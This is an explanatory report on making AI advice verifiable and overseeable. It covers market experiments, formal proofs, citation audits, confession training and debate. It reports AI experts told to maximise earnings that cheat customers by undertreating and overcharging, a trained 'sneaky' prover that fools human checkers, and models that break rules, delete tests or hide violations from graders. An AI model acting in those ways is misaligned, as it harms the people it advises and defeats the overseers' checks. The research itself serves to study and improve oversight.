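
In theory, verifiability and liability should both work. Without either rule, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, so consumers expect only half of their problems to be solved and competition drives the price down to 3. Under verifiability, experts can win customers by charging 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They then earn a profit of 1 on either treatment and have no motive to cheat. Under liability, competition should bring the price to 5. Each rule should double the total income of the eight participants, from 12 to 24.

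When both experts and consumers were human, the market reached 61 per cent of its maximum income without rules, 65 per cent under verifiability and 84 per cent under liability. About 30 per cent of the human experts intended to cheat at least one customer, so most were more honest than the theory predicts. When the expert was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to maximise its own earnings and given no past data, the figures were 37, 39 and 84 per cent, so the AI market matched the human one only under liability. Without rules, 44 per cent of consumers approached the AI, compared with 66 per cent who approached human experts. Staying away was sensible, because the AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5, which left its customers with average earnings of zero.

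Liability made the AI solve every problem it accepted, but the AI charged 8 points whatever the problem. This left its customers 2 points out of 10, barely more than they would have had by staying out of the market. Hu and Lei explain this kind of result with a model in which an expert sets prices and must report the diagnosis truthfully with some probability, which represents the intensity of monitoring. If an untreated small problem would cost a customer £100 and a big one £300, a fully monitored expert who faces no competition diagnoses honestly and charges those same amounts for treatment. The customer gets the right treatment but is no better off than without it. Once monitoring passes a certain level in this model, more of it benefits only the expert. Monitoring can therefore make advice truthful while the provider keeps the gains, though competition between providers should limit this.

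### Disclosing what the AI is told to pursue

Unlike a human mechanic, an AI adviser has an instruction that a customer could in principle read. In the last part of the 2025 study, human experts could let Claude set prices and choose treatments on their behalf. In half of the conditions, they could also choose its objective, such as maximizing the expert's earnings, maximizing both sides' combined earnings, or making both sides' earnings equal.

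Disclosure helped when experts had this choice. Without rules, letting consumers see the chosen objectives raised the share who entered the market from 66 to 80 per cent, and raised the market's income from 52 to 74 per cent of its maximum. The share of consumers who picked a self-interested AI fell from 53 to 11 per cent, while the share who picked one that maximised joint earnings rose from 20 to 58 per cent. But if every AI was self-interested, disclosing that fact lowered participation from 70 to 56 per cent.

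Experts did not know that consumers might see the AI's objective, and any objective shown to consumers was accurate. In a real market, a provider could publish one objective and use another. Without rules, experts earned an average of 1.9 points with a hidden self-interested AI, compared with 1.5 when they chose the objective and consumers saw it. The study therefore argues for regulation to make such disclosures credible. Even an honest disclosure of the prompt would not reveal what training had rewarded.

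### A newer model and a human baseline

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the same kind of market with GPT-5.1 as both experts and consumers. In single-round markets, consumers always entered under liability. Without any rules, they entered only when the experts were instructed to maximise joint earnings. In 16-round markets, prices fell and consumers soon entered, but they mostly looked at the price and did not consider whether it gave the expert a reason to cheat. Self-interested experts kept cheating almost all consumers.

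Erlei and Meub compare the longer markets with a laboratory experiment on people that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011. The table shows the share of big problems that received the cheap treatment, followed by efficiency, which is how much of the possible gain over staying out of the market was achieved. "Reputation" means consumers could recognise experts they had dealt with before.

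| Rules | People, 2011 | GPT-5.1, own earnings | GPT-5.1, joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73%, 13% | 100%, 50% | 6%, 87% |
| Reputation | 64%, 14% | 100%, 19% | 3%, 85% |
| Verifiability | 53%, 34% | 97%, 20% | 3%, 95% |
| Both | 36%, 46% | 100%, 35% | 13%, 84% |

Both rules reduced cheating among people, but the objective in the prompt affected GPT-5.1 far more than the rules did. Reputation hardly restrained the self-interested experts, because consumers kept returning to cheap experts who had cheated them. The experts told to maximise joint earnings were mostly honest, but in the market without rules they charged so little that they lost money, which no real provider could keep doing.

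The human results depend heavily on the setting. In the 2011 experiment, people overcharged 79 per cent of the time in the market without rules. In the 2025 study, only 15 to 20 per cent of human experts overcharged. The 2011 experiment ran over many rounds and paid experts an income if they attracted no customers, while the 2025 study ran online in a single round. So whether AI experts look more or less honest than people depends partly on which group of people they are compared with.

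A one-round laboratory market is useful for isolating incentives. Everyone knows the payoffs, nobody has a reputation to protect, and the experimenters know which treatment was right. It can show that an AI told to earn as much as possible will cheat when the rules allow it, and which rules stop it. It doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots mislead their users, partly because the experts in these experiments never misdiagnose a problem. The evidence on AI pricing is also limited. In the markets with human consumers, Claude set one pair of prices per condition, so hundreds of consumers responded to a handful of decisions. When its prompt included data from simulated AI markets, its price under liability fell from 8 to 6, and the four consumers' combined earnings rose from 7.6 to 13.7.

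Liability in the experiments needed no court, because an expert who diagnosed a big problem had to solve it. Real liability works more like a rare audit. If only one customer in twenty can discover and prove that advice was knowingly false, damages must be many times what the provider gained from it to deter such advice. Erlei and Meub note that such proof is often impossible. Damages also fall on the provider, whose model will change only if the provider can find the wrong answers and train against them. A provider who pays for wrong answers but not for refusals can easily reduce its losses by making the model decline more questions, including many it could have answered well.

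## Can training rest on the parts that can be checked?

Audits and liability change the rewards and penalties for an answer but don't make it easier to check. A developer can instead train a model to give answers that are easier to check, and reward only the answers that pass. This works only if checking an answer takes less effort or skill than producing it, and researchers disagree about how often that is true.

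### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that in many fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it. Football fans can see which team is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds the example of Sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

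Leike's most relevant example for advice is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of the decisions. Leike considers this very high, but the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees deciding at random at that rate would agree on 0.25² + 0.75², or about 63 per cent. The reviews carried real information, but less than the 77 per cent figure suggests. Two committees can also agree on a mistake.

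Leike himself names exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure the ingredients without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor products. Deliberately hidden flaws may be much harder to find than accidental ones. He also leaves open whether checking a program is easier than writing it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it.

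John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such exceptions are the norm. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that research into almost anything in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, would reveal a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice these flaws when he bought the things, so the manufacturers had no reason to remove them. He expects similar unnoticed flaws when people delegate research to AI, because they don't fully understand what they want or know what to look at.

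In the discussion below the post, Wentworth imagines an AI that offers a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. He could follow every step and still not know whether the proof started from the right assumptions about his values. He also describes a product that fails if any one of a hundred workers makes a mistake. After a failure, the worker who built one small connector may be unable to find out whether that connector was the cause.

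Leike's argument requires checking to be easier than producing, which is compatible with Wentworth's examples showing that checking can be hard. A buyer who misses a refrigerator's flaws would still do far worse trying to build one. A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar point, that a purchase can be worthwhile even if a long investigation would have found something better. But a worthwhile purchase is not enough for training, because a model trained on the buyer's verdict will keep any flaw that the buyer never notices.

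Leike's argument holds best for advice that the user already knows how to check, such as a calculation, a train connection or a program with a good set of tests. Wentworth's argument holds for advice where the user doesn't know which questions to ask, such as a diet, a business strategy or a research plan. Many answers, such as advice about a job offer, contain both kinds.

Whether an answer can be checked also depends on its form. An adviser's claim that a 600-digit number is the product of two primes is very hard to check on its own, but a computer can confirm it almost at once if the adviser also supplies the primes. Most methods for making answers checkable similarly require the model to supply evidence that makes its answer easier to confirm.

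### Formal proofs

Mathematics allows the strictest checks. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so a reader need not trust its author. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

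Errors appeared within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI corrected 14 more papers, and a company representative said it had released about half of the results without fully verifying them. OpenAI says it found these problems in its own audit, which is to its credit, but outside mathematicians have had almost no time to check the results.

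An earlier OpenAI release was formally checked in full. In August, the company published ten results with a 249-page manuscript and a complete Lean proof of each result (Quartz, 2026). Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but these proofs contain no skipped steps.

Even a complete Lean proof can establish the wrong theorem. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to translate the original question into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. Lean's subtraction on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that uses it carelessly may not mean what the mathematician intended. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. If a theorem begins "for every number that is both even and odd", it holds whatever it goes on to claim, since there is no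 such number.

This matters for training if the model writes the statement as well as the proof. Proving a statement that is accidentally too easy earns the same reward as proving the right one, and the model will succeed at it more often. Developers can remove this incentive by having experts set the statement in advance. Wentworth points out that formally specifying a computer program often takes as much work as writing it. In mathematics, this approach usually saves more work, because an expert can read a statement and its definitions much faster than a long proof.

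Evaluators still have difficulty checking work that has no formal version. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Little everyday advice can be written in Lean. A program can verify the arithmetic of a drug dose, but not whether the patient described the symptoms correctly.

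### Quoted sources and traceable calculations

For most advice, the nearest thing to a proof is a source the reader can open, but a source helps only if it supports the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested whether sources supported the answers models gave to medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, now an old model, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. These checks were done by a language model, which agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88 per cent of the time. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research assistants, found that between 40 and 80 per cent of citations were accurate, depending on the system.

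Checking whether a source supports a statement doesn't establish whether the statement is true, since the source may be wrong and an unsupported statement may still be right. A model can also quote real text selectively, as Wen and colleagues' trained model sometimes did. But opening a link is quick, and a false citation is much easier to prove than a bad judgement, so citations are a good target for random audits.

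An answer based on a company's own data has no published source to cite. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to record its evidence as it analyses data. When the model runs code, the system automatically records which numbers came from which tables. The model then links a sentence to a computed number, or derives a new claim from earlier ones and explains how it follows from them. A reader who doubts a claim that revenue grew by 12.3 per cent can follow the links back to the sales figures.

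Jin and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and measured how many of them the evidence supported. VeriGraph, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 88 per cent on this measure, and the best of the ordinary data agents, GPT-5.4, scored 79 per cent. VeriGraph also had the highest overall score for its answers, although its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was less than half a point out of 100.

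The system guarantees that a claim is attached to a real number, but not that the number is described correctly. The model could label a profit figure as revenue. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the mistake would at least be at one identifiable link, where an auditor can find it. The reader then has to examine one sentence and one number instead of reconstructing the whole analysis.

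### Training a model to be easy to check

A model can also learn to explain itself so that its errors are visible. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school-level mathematics problems with known answers. They first found that training a strong model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

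Their method trains three models in turn:

- A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A *helpful prover* earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A *deceptive prover*, which the researchers call "sneaky", earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The next verifier then trains on the deceptive prover's most convincing wrong solutions and learns to reject them. The helpful prover has to write solutions that this stricter verifier still accepts. The verifier is much weaker than the provers, so a solution has to be clear enough for a reader who could not have solved the problem.

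The helpful prover's solutions also became clearer to people, although no human took part in the training. Over the rounds, human checkers judged those solutions more accurately. They became less accurate at judging the deceptive prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is skilled at fooling people. A developer would release only the helpful model, but users would have to trust that the developer had done so.

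The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained solely for correct answers. The more accurate model is better if nobody will check the answers. But if a person must approve each one, the helpful prover may be better, because the reviewer may reject a correct answer that looks doubtful and catch a mistake that is laid out clearly.

The method also requires an answer key, since the verifier's training and the provers' rewards both depend on which solutions are right. School mathematics has one, but somebody would have to write one for legal opinions, and a mistake in it would teach the helpful prover to argue clearly for the wrong conclusion.

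### A checker for the checker

A proof in ordinary language has no short final answer to compare with a key, and a correct result doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, addressed this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) by training one model to grade proofs and another to grade the first model's criticism.

Mathematical experts first scored a set of proofs: 1 for a complete one, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The proof checker learned to write a critique and give a score. If the expert's score is s and the checker's is s′, the basic reward is

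1 − |s′ − s|

A checker that gives a bad proof 0 still earns the full reward if it invented the flaw it describes. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker, again from expert judgements, to decide whether the described flaws exist and justify the score. The first checker's reward is multiplied by the second checker's rating, so the right score for an invented reason earns little or nothing. The second checker's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Any mistakes the second checker makes also affect that average.

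The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward, leaving aside a check on the format, is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

The model gets no reward for submitting a worthless proof and calling it perfect, but it can get up to 0.24 if it correctly describes the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

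As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek replaced the human scoring by running the first checker many times on each proof and having the second confirm the flaws the first reported. If a single check found a real flaw 30 per cent of the time, at least one of eight independent checks would find it 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). Repeated checks don't help with a type of flaw that the checker never recognises.

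This procedure relies on a narrow version of Leike's claim. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said people are bad at finding bugs in a large program but can judge much more easily whether a bug someone points out is real. The same seems to be true of proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university competition, with a large amount of computation for each problem.

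Mathematics is close to the best case because experts agree on what a valid proof is, so their scores give the chain of checkers a firm starting point. If the chain started instead from experts' views on business strategy, the second checker would learn to confirm criticisms that those experts find persuasive.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Developers could avoid grading the hard questions if a model trained on checkable ones behaved equally well on the rest. The best-known early test of something similar is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They studied supervision by someone who knows less than the model, using a small model in place of the human. The small model labelled examples, making many mistakes, and a much stronger model learned from those labels.

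They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (strong model's best accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy)

When a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, the gap to recover is the difference between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent right, the strong model 75, and the same model trained on correct labels 90, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. Adding a training term that rewarded the strong model for favouring its own confident answers over the supervisor's raised this to nearly 80 per cent for the largest difference in size between the two models.

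The student evidently did more than copy its teacher's mistakes. But without special methods, it recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap in predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to this report's subject. Burns and colleagues also cautioned that human mistakes may be easier for a future model to imitate than GPT-2's were for GPT-4, because the future model's training text is full of human judgements.

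A later study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024), varied the difficulty of the questions instead of the quality of the labels. It trained models on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as university science. The models often did nearly as well as others trained directly on the hard questions, which is encouraging for questions of the same kind. But both sets had definite answers, so the study can't show that a model trained on physics problems becomes more careful about career advice.

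Benchmark scores suggest that training on checkable work has limits. In a comparison by Majumdar, top scores were near perfect on every mathematics benchmark where the leading models had reached similar scores, while scores on most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes the lower writing scores to matters of taste that no training can settle, but poor carry-over from mathematics to writing would produce the same pattern.

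In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his colleagues had worked on them for much of 2025. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning. If so, the tasks researchers can measure are poor stand-ins for the ones they care about.

### Confessions

OpenAI tried to train honesty separately from performance. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 respond to a task and then write a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions that applied and says whether its answer followed them and where it was unsure or took a shortcut. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The answer's score doesn't fall if the model admits to cheating or rise if the confession is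 dishonest.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke the rules. It would be about 9 per cent if the model broke them in half of the cases, and 44 per cent if it did so in a tenth. The researchers describe the improvement from training as modest, and report that the model often confessed when its main answer contained a lie. They attribute most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had broken a rule.

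The confession also has to be graded. Suppose the grader notices a share d of violations without the confession and assumes the rest never happened. If it scores each confession by whether it matches what the grader noticed, admitting a violation earns d on average and denying it earns 1 − d. Admitting violations then earns more reward only if the grader notices more than half of them, so on a hard-to-check task this training would teach the model to hide them.

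A confession that says where to look changes the calculation. If the grader can confirm a share c of the violations that a confession points out, honesty pays when

c > 1 − d

A grader that finds 30 per cent of violations on its own but can confirm 90 per cent when told where they are would still reward honesty. A grader can easily confirm that a model deleted a test once the confession names the file. It is much harder to confirm that the model chose a weak argument because it sounded better, and a model with no record of its reasons may be unable to report them accurately.

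The separation of rewards can also fail after training. If a company discards every answer with a damaging confession and then trains on the rest, it again penalizes confessing.

### When the true task cannot be graded

Developers can't easily establish that a model's skill carries over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues separate the *true task*, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, from the *training proxy*, a related task that developers can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If a model masters the proxy, developers still can't measure how well it does the true task, because they have no way to grade it. And if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, a model that predicts their results perfectly has learned nothing reliable about honesty.

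Some people in the industry expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to produce good judgement in general. Bowkis and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for this view. They argue that models' success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly, because people can judge most writing fairly reliably and developers could therefore train models on it directly.

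They see two ways to meet the objection. Researchers could develop a theory of how training carries over that is good enough to predict behaviour on the true task, or improve the grading of the true task itself. In one possible test, non-experts supervise the model on questions that only experts can judge, as if no better judge existed, and experts then assess how well it did. Another compares models trained on different proxies, using the recently finished research problems mentioned earlier.

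Such tests would show whether training on the checkable parts carries over to parts that the supervisor can't check but someone else can. A method that works when students supervise an AI on questions their professors can check may fail on questions the professors can't check either. But a method that failed even in the tests would be unlikely to work on those harder questions, so the tests could at least rule out bad proxies with little effort.

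Leike argues that researchers may not need much carry-over. In *Alignment is not solved* he says that weak-to-strong generalisation and several other research areas already have usable measures, and that decisions based on research taste take up only a small part of his colleagues' time. Models could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. Repeating an experiment can catch a result that was due to chance, but not a flaw in the experiment's design. One commenter objected that fuzzy judgement can't be separated from the rest of the work, because even writing code involves dozens of small choices about what to plot or which pattern deserves attention. Another doubted that the "performance gap recovered" metric captures the hard problem at all.

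### What the checkable parts leave out

Rewarding only the parts of advice that can be checked may also make the parts that can't be checked worse. In the effort model described earlier, an adviser with limited attention moves all of it to whatever raises its score most.

Suppose the score is the share of an answer's claims that have a supporting source. An answer about a new medicine contains eight claims from the manufacturer's leaflet and two warnings that are based on the patient's history and have no supporting source. It scores 80 per cent. Without the warnings it would score 100, but the patient would lose the only advice that was not in the leaflet. Rewarding answers for covering what the patient needs would help, but someone would have to know what the patient needs in order to score them.

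VeriGraph's results suggest that such a loss is not inevitable. On a test of open-ended research reports, it scored 3.31 for content, against 3.39 for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, so training for traceable claims did not clearly reduce content quality there. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.55 on the same test while leaving more of its claims without recoverable evidence. A buyer who ranked these systems by traceability alone would choose VeriGraph over Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though VeriGraph wrote weaker reports.

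A developer can reduce the risk by making checks a requirement for passing instead of awarding points for them. The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, for example, fails a document that contains a material hallucination. Because extra citations earn no points under this approach, the model gains nothing by replacing a useful judgement with another citation. But it could still avoid failing by making fewer claims, and an evaluator who cannot fully check the remaining judgements would still have to score them.

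## Can a second AI help a weaker evaluator find errors?

A second AI can look for faults in the parts of an answer that automatic checks don't cover and report them to the evaluator. Researchers call such methods *scalable oversight* because they are meant to let a weaker evaluator judge the work of a stronger system. These methods rely on Leike's observation that confirming a bug is easier than finding it.

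### Critique

In the simplest version, a model criticises an answer and a person decides whether the criticism is right. At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues (2022) had models criticise summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by other models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that such critiques helped people find flaws but also included invented problems. In the CriticGPT study, people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

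Invented problems matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic reports a bug in 16 of those and in 20 of the 80 sound programs. Most of its 36 reports are false. An evaluator who can test each report catches 16 bugs with little effort, but one who believes every report also rejects 20 sound programs.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. Critique can keep up with stronger models only if their ability to criticise improves at least as much as their answers become harder to criticise. The AI reviewers that Greenblatt found easy to mislead had not been trained as critics, so that finding provides little evidence about how well a trained critic would do.

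### Debate and consultancy

A critic can be wrong, so an evaluator could let the model that wrote the answer reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AIs take turns arguing for opposite answers to a question. A judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards that AI.

Suppose a tenant asks whether her 60-page lease lets her leave early without a penalty. One AI says yes and quotes clause 14, which allows tenants to leave with two months' notice. The other says no, because clause 31 suspends clause 14 during the first year, and she moved in eight months ago. The first AI replies that clause 31 applies only to business tenants. The second quotes the clause's opening words, "every tenant". The judge can now settle the dispute by reading one line of the lease.

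This narrowing gives the method its power. If every claim rests on ten others, and this continues for five levels, the argument contains 100,000 basic claims. The debaters choose one disputed claim at each level, so the judge checks only one basic claim at the end. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a judge limited to fairly quick computations could in principle settle a very large class of problems this way, including many it could never solve alone.

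Debate depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. This holds in the lease example because the opponent can quote a line that contradicts the false claim about business tenants. It may fail if the lie is simple and the refutation takes an hour to explain. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some indirect support for the assumption, but its questions were subjective, and a model's beliefs can be false.

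Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the common version, the experimenters assign the AI the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses which answer to defend, as an ordinary chatbot does.

Whether debate looks useful can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the AI would be right 80 per cent of the time if it could choose its answer. A judge who always believes it scores 80 per cent under open consultancy but only 50 per cent under assigned consultancy. If the same judge scores 70 per cent with debate, then debate is 20 points better than assigned consultancy but 10 points worse than open consultancy.

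### When the debaters know something the judge does not

In early experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022), short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judges, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same advantage with AI debaters and weaker AI judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because training for persuasion might have reduced their accuracy.

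*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters. A researcher involved in the work said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that an AI judge in earlier experiments believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it had to. With a better-calibrated judge, debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters made verdicts significantly more accurate.

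In all of these successful experiments, the debaters could supply facts that the judge could not otherwise get, so part of the benefit may have come from retrieving the right passage rather than from exposing bad reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which included tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

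### When nothing is hidden

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, and a copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution without a critic. Macro-F1, the measure of agreement with the true verdicts introduced earlier, changed as follows:

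| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, because the judge then did better without a critic. In the three pairs where debate helped, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false rejections, because a false positive rewards a wrong answer.

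Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In all five pairs, the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough. The judge also had to test what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that the three successful judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In one of the other pairs, the judge worked through the problem in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and it summarised the disagreement instead of resolving it.

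Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts. A single critique may therefore be a shorter substitute for a full debate when the aim is just to score an answer. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the pairs where debate helped were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update by the same researchers that added mathematics, again found gains only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

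### Human judges and AI judges

Most of these experiments used AI judges instead of people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

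Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. Consultancy with an assigned answer left it about the same, at 51 per cent before and 49 after, although people became more confident. This is good evidence that debate moved people towards the right answer, but weaker evidence that it beats consultancy. The percentages imply about 92 participants in one group and 80 in the other, so the final difference of 9 points has a standard error of almost 8 and could be due to chance. The debate group also started lower. Participants chose between two statements, so 58 per cent is only a little better than guessing.

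People's confidence after a debate helped identify the more accurate verdicts. Participants who judged alone or before a group discussion were right 61 per cent of the time. In the 28 per cent of verdicts where their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75 per cent of the time. A developer could keep the confident verdicts and send the others to an expert. Weighting each group's votes by confidence gave an accuracy of 65 per cent after the debate, up from 46 per cent before it. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve people's accuracy.

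For AI judges, the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 (which might be chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. A simpler explanation for the stronger judges is that their training already covered most of the facts, so debate could do little to raise their scores and could lower them. A developer cannot assume that a method tested on people will also work with an AI judge, or the reverse.

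### Evaluators who trust the AI from the start

People who use a chatbot usually see its answer before checking anything, and may expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined how this affects simple forms of oversight. They began with data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and who thought that cross-examining the model had contributed.

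The transcripts suggest otherwise for the part of the study that tested factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues propose that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Questioning the model may still have helped, since people presumably ask more about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear in the other part of the study, which used long stories that participants had no time to read in full and could not have known about beforehand.

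An invented example shows why the strategy works at first and fails later. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 per cent of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives 55 per cent. A model is right on 60 per cent of questions, whether or not the person knows them. Together they reach

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76

although the person has not detected a single error in the model's answers to questions he could not answer himself. Now suppose a stronger model gets right everything the person knows and 90 per cent of the rest. The model alone scores 94 per cent, and so does the team. The person's knowledge no longer adds anything, and the remaining errors all lie where he has always trusted the model.

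Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions after chatting freely with GPT-3.5. Half also read the model's arguments for both options. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People without the extra arguments scored 69 per cent, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model.

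The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they stated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI, and revised their estimates again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right; it was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

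This guidance did not help. Participants who received it answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 per cent for the others. The guidance group did significantly worse in the first of two waves of participants, but there was no difference in the second, so the guidance may not be harmful. Neither group beat the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting every answer from the model.

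More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in the model's wrong answers after their research than before. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding no contradiction is a legitimate reason to become a little more confident. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones, and that 75 per cent of answers are right. After an empty search, the chance that the answer is right is

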